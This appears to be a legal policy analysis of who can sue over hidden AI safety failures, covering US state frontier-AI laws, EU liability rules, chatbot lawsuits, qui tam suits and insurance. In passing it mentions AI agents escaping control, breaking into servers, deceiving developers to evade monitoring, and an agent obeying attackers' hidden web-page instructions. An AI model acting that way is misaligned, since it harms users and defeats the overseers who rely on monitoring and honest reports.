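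The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat much of the text of SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All three place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This definition would exclude a very capable model trained with less computing power.

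Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
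| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
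| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits | Not mentioned | The act creates no right to sue | The act creates no right to sue |

These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The hospital model harms one patient at a time and does none of these things, so its developer could hide the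 failed dosing test, and even lie about it, without breaking any of the three laws.

Many of the AI break-ins of 2026 would probably fall outside the reporting duty too. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody might still qualify if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

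Incident reports are also little help to victims. All three states exempt them from public-records requests and publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A victim could ask for the developer's copy in discovery, but only after suing.

Illinois's audits are the strongest of these tools against concealment, because the auditor can read unredacted documents without first suspecting misconduct. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and told the truth about catastrophic risk, not whether the model is safe. California considered requiring similar audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

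The penalties look small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer hides a dangerous test result to avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million. If the attorney general has a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make hiding the result unprofitable. Even ten violations would cost at most $10 million in California and $28 million in either of the other states.

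### Why legislators left out private suits

New York's act says that it creates no private right of action, and the Illinois General Assembly wrote an equivalent clause into SB 315. SB 53 says only that the attorney general alone can sue for the civil penalty. (An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under its whistleblower provisions.)

SB 53's legislative findings contain a long case for transparency but no mention of private suits, so the legislators' reasons must partly be inferred. One reason is probably that they wanted information more than punishment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify those disclosures. If every disclosure could start a lawsuit, developers would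 have a reason to write as little as possible. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The duties are also hard to enforce through damages claims. A patient would struggle to show that a missing framework or a late report caused an injury. A fixed payment to anyone who sued would avoid that problem, but it would encourage the kind of suits that worried Landes and Posner, those over harmless paperwork errors.

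Politics probably mattered as well. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 had weaker requirements, and late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the result. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. The bills might have lost some of this support if they had included a right to sue.

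But New York's RAISE Act already lacked a private right of action in an earlier version, so the omission was not a late concession. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes that version as including penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

New York legislators made a similar choice about consumer law in 2025, when they let only the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices. Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the Fair Business Practices Act* (2025) recounts that the original bill would have let private parties sue over them too, with $1,000 in damages on top of their actual loss. Private parties can still sue over deception, but only if it affects consumers broadly, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A New Yorker who bought a chatbot subscription because of a false safety claim might be able to sue, while a company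 with an individually negotiated contract probably could not.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all three laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's safety rules closely followed the state ones.

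The sponsors narrowed the override before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce their general laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

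Senators have discussed a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

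Injured people can't claim damages under SB 53, so the scope of a federal override matters more to them than whether SB 53 survives. An override limited to rules on safety reports would still allow product liability and negligence suits. One that covered every state rule affecting AI models might take away the claims people can bring now.

### Complaints but no damages under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also relies on public enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most products built with AI. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, and a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office. The Act gives neither of them a right to damages.

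Consumer organizations have somewhat more power. The EU's rules on collective actions cover the Act, so an approved organization can ask a court to stop a breach that harms consumers' collective interests. To win money, it would still need a right to compensation under another law.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive was meant to make such claims easier. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, judges would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

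### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. Lawyers have long disputed whether the old directive, from 1985, covers software. The old directive still governs older products, but frontier developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most of what they sell. Substantially modifying an old model can also bring it under the new directive.

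A patient must prove that the model was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the patient doesn't have to prove that managers were careless or knew about the failed test.

Two sets of rules help a claimant who can't see inside the product:

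1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the disputed point is likely.

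The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability in most countries by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The failed dosing test would defeat that defence, so the patient has good reason to ask for the test results.

If the developer refused to hand over the test log, the court would presume that the model was defective. This threat is much more effective than a small fine against a company with something to hide. But the presumption applies only to evidence the company still has, so a developer that had routinely erased its logs before anyone complained might avoid it. The patient would then have to rely on the rule about technical complexity.

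The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Hidden failure | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| A hospital model injures a patient after failing an internal test | Yes |
| A chatbot's defect damages a user's mental health | Yes, if the harm is medically recognized |
| An AI agent destroys someone's private photographs | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's servers | No, because only natural persons can claim |
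| A coding assistant steers customers away from a competing cloud host | No, because this is a business's loss of sales |
| A developer hides a failed test, but nobody has been hurt yet | No |

Because the patient doesn't have to prove fault, the case could also end without anyone learning that managers hid the test. A developer that expected to lose simply because the dose was wrong could settle early and keep its internal messages private.

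### The chatbot suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American plaintiffs have so far tested product liability and negligence law mainly in suits over chatbots and mental health. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

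The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

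In the leading case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans. They sued in a San Francisco court in August 2025 for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. They also allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing to release the model before a competitor's, and later weakened its rules on discussing self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month.

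Concealment matters more in these cases than under the European directive. In a negligence claim, a failed test helps prove that the company knew of a danger and didn't take reasonable care. It also helps prove a failure to warn. In California, a company that deliberately hid a danger may owe punitive damages on top of compensation.

The families had an unusual advantage in bringing suit because they could read the conversations on their children's phones or accounts. The hospital's patient may never see what the model wrote, and might blame the doctor. American courts generally don't allow product liability or negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company whose sales fell because a model degraded its service would need a contract or competition claim.

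### Lost money or property in California

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Anyone could use it to sue on behalf of the public until 2004, when voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice. The California Attorney General's Office didn't have to show such a loss to sue OpenAI in November 2026.

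The required loss can be small. In 2011 the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers said they wouldn't have bought them without the label. A hospital that paid for the dosing model because its developer advertised it as thoroughly tested could make the same argument. The patient's physical injury, even if far more serious than the hospital's loss, does not by itself count as lost money or property.

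Private plaintiffs can win a court order and get their money back, but they can't recover damages. If the hospital paid $2 million for a model that would have been worth $1.5 million to an informed buyer, it could ask for $500,000. It couldn't use this law to recover $3 million spent treating patients who received the wrong dose.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with allegations, citing newspaper and television reports, that AI agents escaped control, including one that sent a false report to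 the Philadelphia police.

The nonprofits must also have lost money or property. Their best precedent is probably a 2023 case in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna. The association had spent staff time helping its members respond to an Aetna policy that threatened the association's mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit didn't count. A nonprofit that already worked on online safety and had to divert staff to deal with AI incidents might therefore qualify. It is much less clear whether a judge would stop five companies from developing AI on that basis.

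The law's ban on unlawful practices might also offer a way around SB 53's limits, because it lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, including some that give them no right to sue directly. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the statute says it doesn't limit remedies under existing law. By contrast, California's consumer privacy act expressly bars people from using violations of it as the basis for suits under other laws. A customer who lost money because a developer lied about catastrophic risk could therefore argue that the lie was an unlawful practice. The developer would reply that legislators wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

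### When a competitor breaks a safety rule

A developer that pays for careful testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. EU law has allowed competitors to sue over a similar problem. In *Muñoz v. Frumar* (2002), a Spanish grower complained that a British importer was selling grapes under the wrong variety names, in breach of EU labelling rules. The British inspectorate took no action. The EU's Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce those rules against a competitor in a civil court. It observed that such practices are often hard to detect and that private suits can supplement inspectors' work.

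A careful AI developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, because it too is an EU regulation that binds companies directly. But the labelling rules were partly meant to ensure fair trade between sellers, while the AI Act emphasises health, safety and fundamental rights more. The Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A defendant would argue that this bars competitors from suing, although the clause may be meant only to exclude national authorities.

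Germany offers a clearer route. Its unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as unfair if that statute is partly meant to regulate conduct in the market and the breach noticeably harms consumers or other businesses. A competitor can then seek an injunction, and damages if the breach was at least negligent. German companies often begin with a warning letter, which costs far less than a trial.

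The EU's Court of Justice supported this approach in a 2024 case in which a pharmacist accused a competitor, who sold medicines through Amazon, of breaking data protection law by processing customers' health data without their consent. The court held that EU data protection law doesn't prevent countries from allowing competitors to bring such suits. It is uncertain whether German judges would treat the AI Act's testing duties as rules about market conduct. A German plaintiff also has no equivalent of American discovery, so it would need good evidence of the breach before suing.

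In the United States, a competitor would have to sue over a developer's false or misleading advertising rather than its unsafe conduct. The federal Lanham Act bans false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that a plaintiff must show harm to its sales or business reputation, which rules out consumers. A competitor that wins can get an injunction, compensation for its losses and sometimes the defendant's profits.

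Another Supreme Court decision from 2014 suggests that government enforcement of a safety law needn't block such a suit. POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink with "pomegranate blueberry" on its label that was only 0.3% pomegranate juice. Private parties can't enforce the federal food-labelling statute, but the justices let POM use the Lanham Act. They reasoned that competitors may learn about unfair practices sooner and more accurately than regulators do. (A jury later found for Coca-Cola.)

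A careful developer could probably win if its rival lied about something that outsiders can test. Suppose the rival advertises that its hospital model gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong. The model should then make about five errors at most on a test of 5,000 questions, so 100 errors would be strong evidence that the claim was false. Discovery might also produce an internal test that the model failed. The careful developer would still have to show that hospitals chose the rival because of the advertised error rate.

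The same suit would be much harder to win if the rival had said only that its model was "thoroughly tested". A judge might dismiss this as puffery, the vague praise that buyers are expected to discount. A false statement that no internal test had found a serious problem would be specific enough to sue over, but the competitor would have little evidence to challenge it. Leaving the failed test out of a report is generally not false advertising unless the omission makes something else in the report misleading.

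A competitor may find lies about catastrophic risk the hardest to challenge. It can't easily test whether a rival's unreleased model can disable monitoring inside the rival's systems. A statement written for regulators may also not count as advertising, and few customers may have chosen a product because of it. Once their states' laws are in force, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can sue a large developer over such a statement without showing that anyone lost a sale because of it.

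## Proposals to widen or narrow the right to sue over unsafe AI

Much of the argument over new legislation is about whether private plaintiffs should be able to sue before a false safety claim has harmed them, as attorneys general sometimes can, and how much help they should get in proving their case.

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, both think this would work better (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But existing law is unsettled, with few precedents to show how careful a developer has to be or how much of the blame falls on a customer who told the model what to do.

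Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). In October, Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). More liability bills may follow in January, when Democrats take control of Congress (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

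### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. Parents can already sue the maker if such a car injures a child.

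A claimant could win by proving any one of these:

1. The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, which includes training and testing.
2. The developer did not give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The developer made a specific promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been.

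In each case the failure must also have harmed the claimant. The bill defines harm to include injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

Several provisions would help people who can't inspect the model. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. The four-year deadline for suing would start only when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, so a developer couldn't keep quiet until the deadline passed. Developers also couldn't use their contracts to waive these rights.

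Under the bill, individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. The bill doesn't list companies as possible plaintiffs, although its headings refer to harm to businesses, so a cloud company that lost sign-ups might have no claim. Because liability depends on harm, even an attorney general apparently couldn't use the bill's main provisions against a developer that had hidden a failed test but had not yet hurt anyone.

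In June 2026 BillTrack50 still listed referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the bill's last action. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. But Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages, has similar liability terms, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

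### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. Injured people would sue under the state's ordinary product liability law, and the act would give courts extra guidance on what makes a model defective.

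Testing is a large part of that guidance. A court would have to consider whether the developer's pre-release tests were reasonable in scope, rigor and independence, and whether it kept records of the results and of any decision to release the model despite known risks. Following industry practice would not be a complete defense, which answers the earlier objection that courts rarely hold a company liable for using the industry's standard precautions.

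The developer would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for at least six years after release. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. American discovery law lets a company routinely erase records before anyone suspects it of wrongdoing, and the rule would close that gap. But the penalty may be too weak for the worst cases. A log showing that managers knew about a danger can lead to punitive damages, so a developer might rather face the court's assumption than produce the log.

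The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would cover disasters that involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over twelve months, so the deaths of 100 patients in different hospitals would count. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proving a defect a significant hurdle for plaintiffs.

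The product liability bill addresses hidden misconduct by making it easier to find out what the developer knew, while the catastrophe bill removes the need to find out. Neither bill lets a private person sue before somebody is harmed.

### The case against new rights to sue

The best-developed argument against private enforcement comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, an October 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Goldberg and Hansen accept that people injured by AI should be able to sue under existing law, but they object to laws that let private lawyers collect penalties when nobody has been hurt.

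Illinois's biometric privacy law is their main example. It lets people claim $1,000 or more per violation if a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without proper disclosure. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs need not show any actual injury. There had been nine cases in the year before the ruling, and there were 134 in the year after it. The restaurant chain White Castle faced a potential $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees. (Illinois has since limited damages to one violation per person.)

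Goldberg and Hansen also cite the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, under which private lawyers filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before. They quote a study that found plaintiffs in the Illinois cases received $506 on average, while the lawyers received $11.5 million. The comparison is misleading because the $506 is per person, while the $11.5 million seems to cover a whole case.

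Some proposals to narrow the right to sue would leave enforcement of any new AI law to attorneys general, who usually investigate before suing and can let a well-meaning company fix its mistake. When California's attorney general sent companies notices about breaches of the state's privacy law, 75% came into compliance.

Both authors work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, but the abuses they describe are real. Their examples are a strong reason not to attach fixed penalties to paperwork duties like those in SB 53, but they are weak evidence about hidden misconduct because almost all the violations were easy to see and count. Employees know when they scan a finger, and California's privacy notices often concerned things anybody could check on a website, such as a missing link.

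The paper also offers little argument against the AI LEAD Act or the Future of Life Institute's bills, since all three require private plaintiffs to show harm. Goldberg and Hansen would still object to creating new claims where they think existing ones suffice. The paper conflicts more sharply with a kind of suit that none of the three bills includes.

### Suing for the state and sharing the penalty

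Under the False Claims Act, a federal law from 1863, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. The person suing is usually an employee of the company, and the case goes like this:

1. The employee files the complaint in secret and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence.
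2. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days. Judges often extend this, sometimes for years. The Department can meanwhile demand documents and testimony from the company.
3. The Department takes over the case, leaves the employee to pursue it alone, or asks the judge to dismiss it.
4. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
5. The employee usually gets 15% to 25% of the money if the Department took over, and 25% to 30% if it did not.

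The Justice Department publishes annual totals:

| Year to 30 September | Qui tam suits filed | All recoveries under the Act | Recoveries from qui tam suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 979 | Over $2.9 billion | Over $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | 1,297 | Over $6.8 billion | Over $5.3 billion |

(The totals include court judgments, some of which may shrink on appeal.)

About four-fifths of the money in both years came from cases that private persons started. That is probably the best evidence that paying insiders exposes concealed fraud, and it compares well with Davis and Lande's findings on private antitrust suits. But most qui tam suits recover nothing, and the Department takes over only a minority of them.

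One recent case closely resembles a hidden safety failure. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with software security flaws while claiming to meet security standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina manager brought the suit and received $1.9 million. The company admitted no liability.

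An engineer at a frontier developer could already sue under the False Claims Act if the developer had lied about a safety test to a federal agency that bought the model. If the developer had lied only to private customers, the Act wouldn't apply, and a legislature would have to pass a similar law to allow such a suit.

Such a law could face constitutional challenges. Federal courts normally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury. The Supreme Court allowed qui tam suits in 2000 because the government can assign its own claim for damages to someone else, but it is less clear whether this reasoning applies when the government has lost no money. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are unconstitutional because they give a federal officer's powers to someone who hasn't been appointed. The government appealed. State courts don't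 have to follow the federal injury rule, so a state law might be safer, though Goldberg and Hansen consider that freedom part of the problem.

### Five designs and one failed test

A legislature that bans false statements about safety tests must also decide who can enforce the ban. It could limit enforcement to the attorney general or also allow suits by injured people, competitors, approved consumer or safety organizations, or insiders suing on the state's behalf.

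Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets makes an office agent that reads email and pays bills. In an internal test, the agent fails because 3% of the time it obeys instructions that attackers have hidden in web pages. Fixing this would delay the release and cost $40 million. The developer releases the agent anyway and tells customers that it passed. The penalty for the lie is $200 million.

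At first nobody is hurt. Then thieves use the weakness to steal $30 from each of a million users. Finally, an attack through the same weakness shuts down payment systems and causes $200 billion in damage.

| Who can enforce the ban | Who would notice | Who could sue, and when | Who could get the test records | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general only | Officials, if they inspect or someone tips them off | The attorney general, at any stage | The attorney general, by subpoena | $200 million penalty and an order to correct the claim |
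| Injured persons | Users and their banks, once money disappears | Users after the thefts, victims after the disaster | Plaintiffs' lawyers, in discovery | Up to $30 million for the thefts, then whatever assets the developer has |
| Competitors | A rival that attacks the released agent in its own tests | A rival that has lost sales, at any stage | The rival's outside lawyers, in discovery | The rival's lost profits and an order to stop the claim |
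| Approved organizations | The organization, if it can afford testing or hears from an insider | The organization, at any stage | The organization's lawyers, in discovery | An order to correct the claim, and damages for users if the law allows |
| Insiders suing for the state | An employee who saw the result | The employee, at any stage | The attorney general, by subpoena, with the employee's help | $200 million penalty, with $30 million to $60 million for the employee |

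Before anyone is hurt, a developer profits from lying unless it has at least a 20% chance of paying the penalty. Suppose the attorney general has a 5% chance of discovering the lie unaided. If five employees know about the test and a reward gives each of them a 5% chance of coming forward, the overall chance of discovery rises to about 26%, and the developer is better off fixing the agent. But if a quarter of the cases failed in court, the chance of paying the penalty would fall just below 20%, and lying would be profitable again.

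The other private designs add much less at this stage. A rival or a safety organization could attack the agent 5,000 times and record about 150 failures. This would show that the agent was vulnerable, but not that the developer had lied about its own test. Customers who would have paid less for an agent that had failed might have a claim under present California law if they learned of the failure. A person who only faced a risk of theft would have no claim in federal court. In a passage that Goldberg and Hansen quote, the Supreme Court compared such a person to a woman who gets home safely after driving near a reckless driver.

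An attorney general could also pay employees for information without letting them sue, as the Antitrust Division does. Qui tam has the advantage of letting an employee continue the suit if the attorney general isn't interested, which matters most when the government depends on the developer.

After the thefts, each user would have little reason to sue. Many would not notice a $30 payment, and those who did might blame a shop. A bank could spot the pattern across thousands of accounts but might not connect it with the agent. A class action for all the users would be worth $30 million. With the costs and odds from the earlier class-action example, a lawyer would spend $10 million to bring the case and expect a fee of $2.25 million. Trebling the damages would not make the case profitable. Even if the users recovered the full $30 million, the developer would be $10 million better off than if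 it had fixed the agent.

The AI LEAD Act counts financial loss as harm and lets attorneys general claim damages on behalf of individuals, so a state could recover the $30 million. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill relies on state law that usually excludes purely financial losses. Both bills would void contract terms that stop customers from suing. Congress could override agreements to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that states generally can't, so that part of the institute's bill would probably fail against such agreements.

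An approved organization may suit this stage best, because it can sue on everyone's behalf without needing to make a profit. It would still need funding, and if the government chose which organizations to approve, it could exclude its critics.

After the disaster, everyone would notice, and thousands of victims would have reason to sue. The developer could pay them at most 25 cents of each dollar it owed. A $200 million penalty would hardly matter by then, and an attorney general who collected it could leave less money for the victims.

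The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill differ on whether customers should be liable for damages a developer can't pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, victims can seek compensation from the businesses that deployed an insolvent developer's agent. This would be harsh on a small company that believed the developer, but it would give large customers a strong reason to demand the test results before buying. The institute exempts customers because they have little ability to test a model or protect themselves from it. Its bill instead lets victims recover the whole loss from any of the frontier developers that contributed to the model, which doesn't help if the insolvent developer was the only one.

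Governments sometimes cover losses that private companies can't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of nuclear accidents, where the state may act as a reinsurer of last resort. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of a hidden failure.

### What safeguards cost in detection

Legislators can make abusive suits less likely, but some safeguards would also discourage people from exposing hidden violations.

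The mildest limit on the right to sue is to make the plaintiff notify the authority first. In a qui tam case the notice is secret, so it delays the suit with little risk to the evidence. But customers may go on using an unsafe agent for years while the case is sealed, so the authority should be able to warn them. The US Clean Water Act also requires 60 days' notice to the polluter, which makes sense if the aim is to stop the pollution. But a developer with an incriminating log could use those 60 days to make it harder to find, even though deleting it would by then be illegal.

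A notice requirement is much more damaging if it also lets the developer fix the problem and avoid any penalty. The developer of the office agent could lie, save $40 million, and spend the money only after receiving a notice. Its employees would have little reason to speak up because there would be no penalty to share. A right to fix mistakes is better suited to late reports and missing links than to deliberate concealment.

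The authority's right to take over a case barely reduces detection, since employees usually want the government's help. A right to dismiss the case is more likely to deter them from reporting. Suppose an engineer would lose $15 million in shares and future pay by reporting, and would receive $40 million if the case succeeded, which she thinks is 50% likely. Her expected reward is $20 million, more than she would lose, so she reports. If she also sees a one in three chance that a government friendly to the developer would have the case dismissed, her expected reward falls to about $13 million and she keeps quiet, even if the government never uses that power.

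The Justice Department has broad discretion to seek dismissal of private suits under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that once the department has joined a case, judges should grant its request to dismiss in all but exceptional circumstances. A legislature worried about political favoritism could require the government to give public reasons for such requests, and could give judges more room to refuse them.

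Requiring proof of concealment would stop most of the suits that worry Goldberg and Hansen. A lawyer could not collect a penalty for a report filed one day late unless the developer had been hiding something. But demanding that proof in the complaint would be a mistake, because only insiders would have it. The rival or safety organization with records of 150 failures would lose before it could ask for the test log. A better rule might require specific evidence of a false claim at the start, and proof of concealment after a limited first phase of discovery like the one Justice Stevens favored in *Twombly*.

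Developers could also respond by testing less, since they can't conceal results they don't have. The False Claims Act partly guards against this by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. The institute's product liability bill does so by making inadequate testing a reason to find the model defective.

Limits on lawyers' fees discourage firms from searching for violations before they discourage them from suing. In the earlier class-action example, a law firm that searched for its own cases expected a profit of $3 million on each. If a judge cut the fee from 25% of the award to 20%, the expected fee would fall by $3.6 million. The firm would still take a case that a journalist had already uncovered, but it would lose money by looking for one. A limit on the total penalty for one course of conduct, or higher fees for lawyers who find a violation themselves, would discourage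 searching less.

### An insurer with a right to inspect

None of these designs gives a private person access to the test records before somebody suspects a problem. An insurer could require access as a condition of cover. It would lose money if the agent caused a disaster, so before release it would want to know about any failed test.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes its main example from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect and rate power plants, and operators pay higher premiums for plants with worse ratings. An insurer of frontier AI could similarly raise its premium or refuse cover until the developer fixed its agent. If the law required cover, a refusal would stop the developer from releasing the agent.

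The paper argues that this would work only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The requirement should apply to a few leading developers and to named catastrophic risks. With a broad requirement, insurers would spread their attention over many companies and small claims.
- The cover should be large, around $2 billion or more, and the insurer should not be able to exclude the worst risks.
- Developers should not be able to use an insurance company that they own and that insures only them, since it would do little to restrain them.
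- The insurer should be financially strong and specialized, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers.
- Liability should be strict. If developers were liable only for falling below industry standards, a single insurer could save money by keeping those standards low.

Insurers would probably not offer this cover voluntarily. Those consulted for the paper suggested charging roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and thought the market would fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The paper therefore proposes encouraging developers to form their own insurer and threatening to make the insurance industry create one. The author works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

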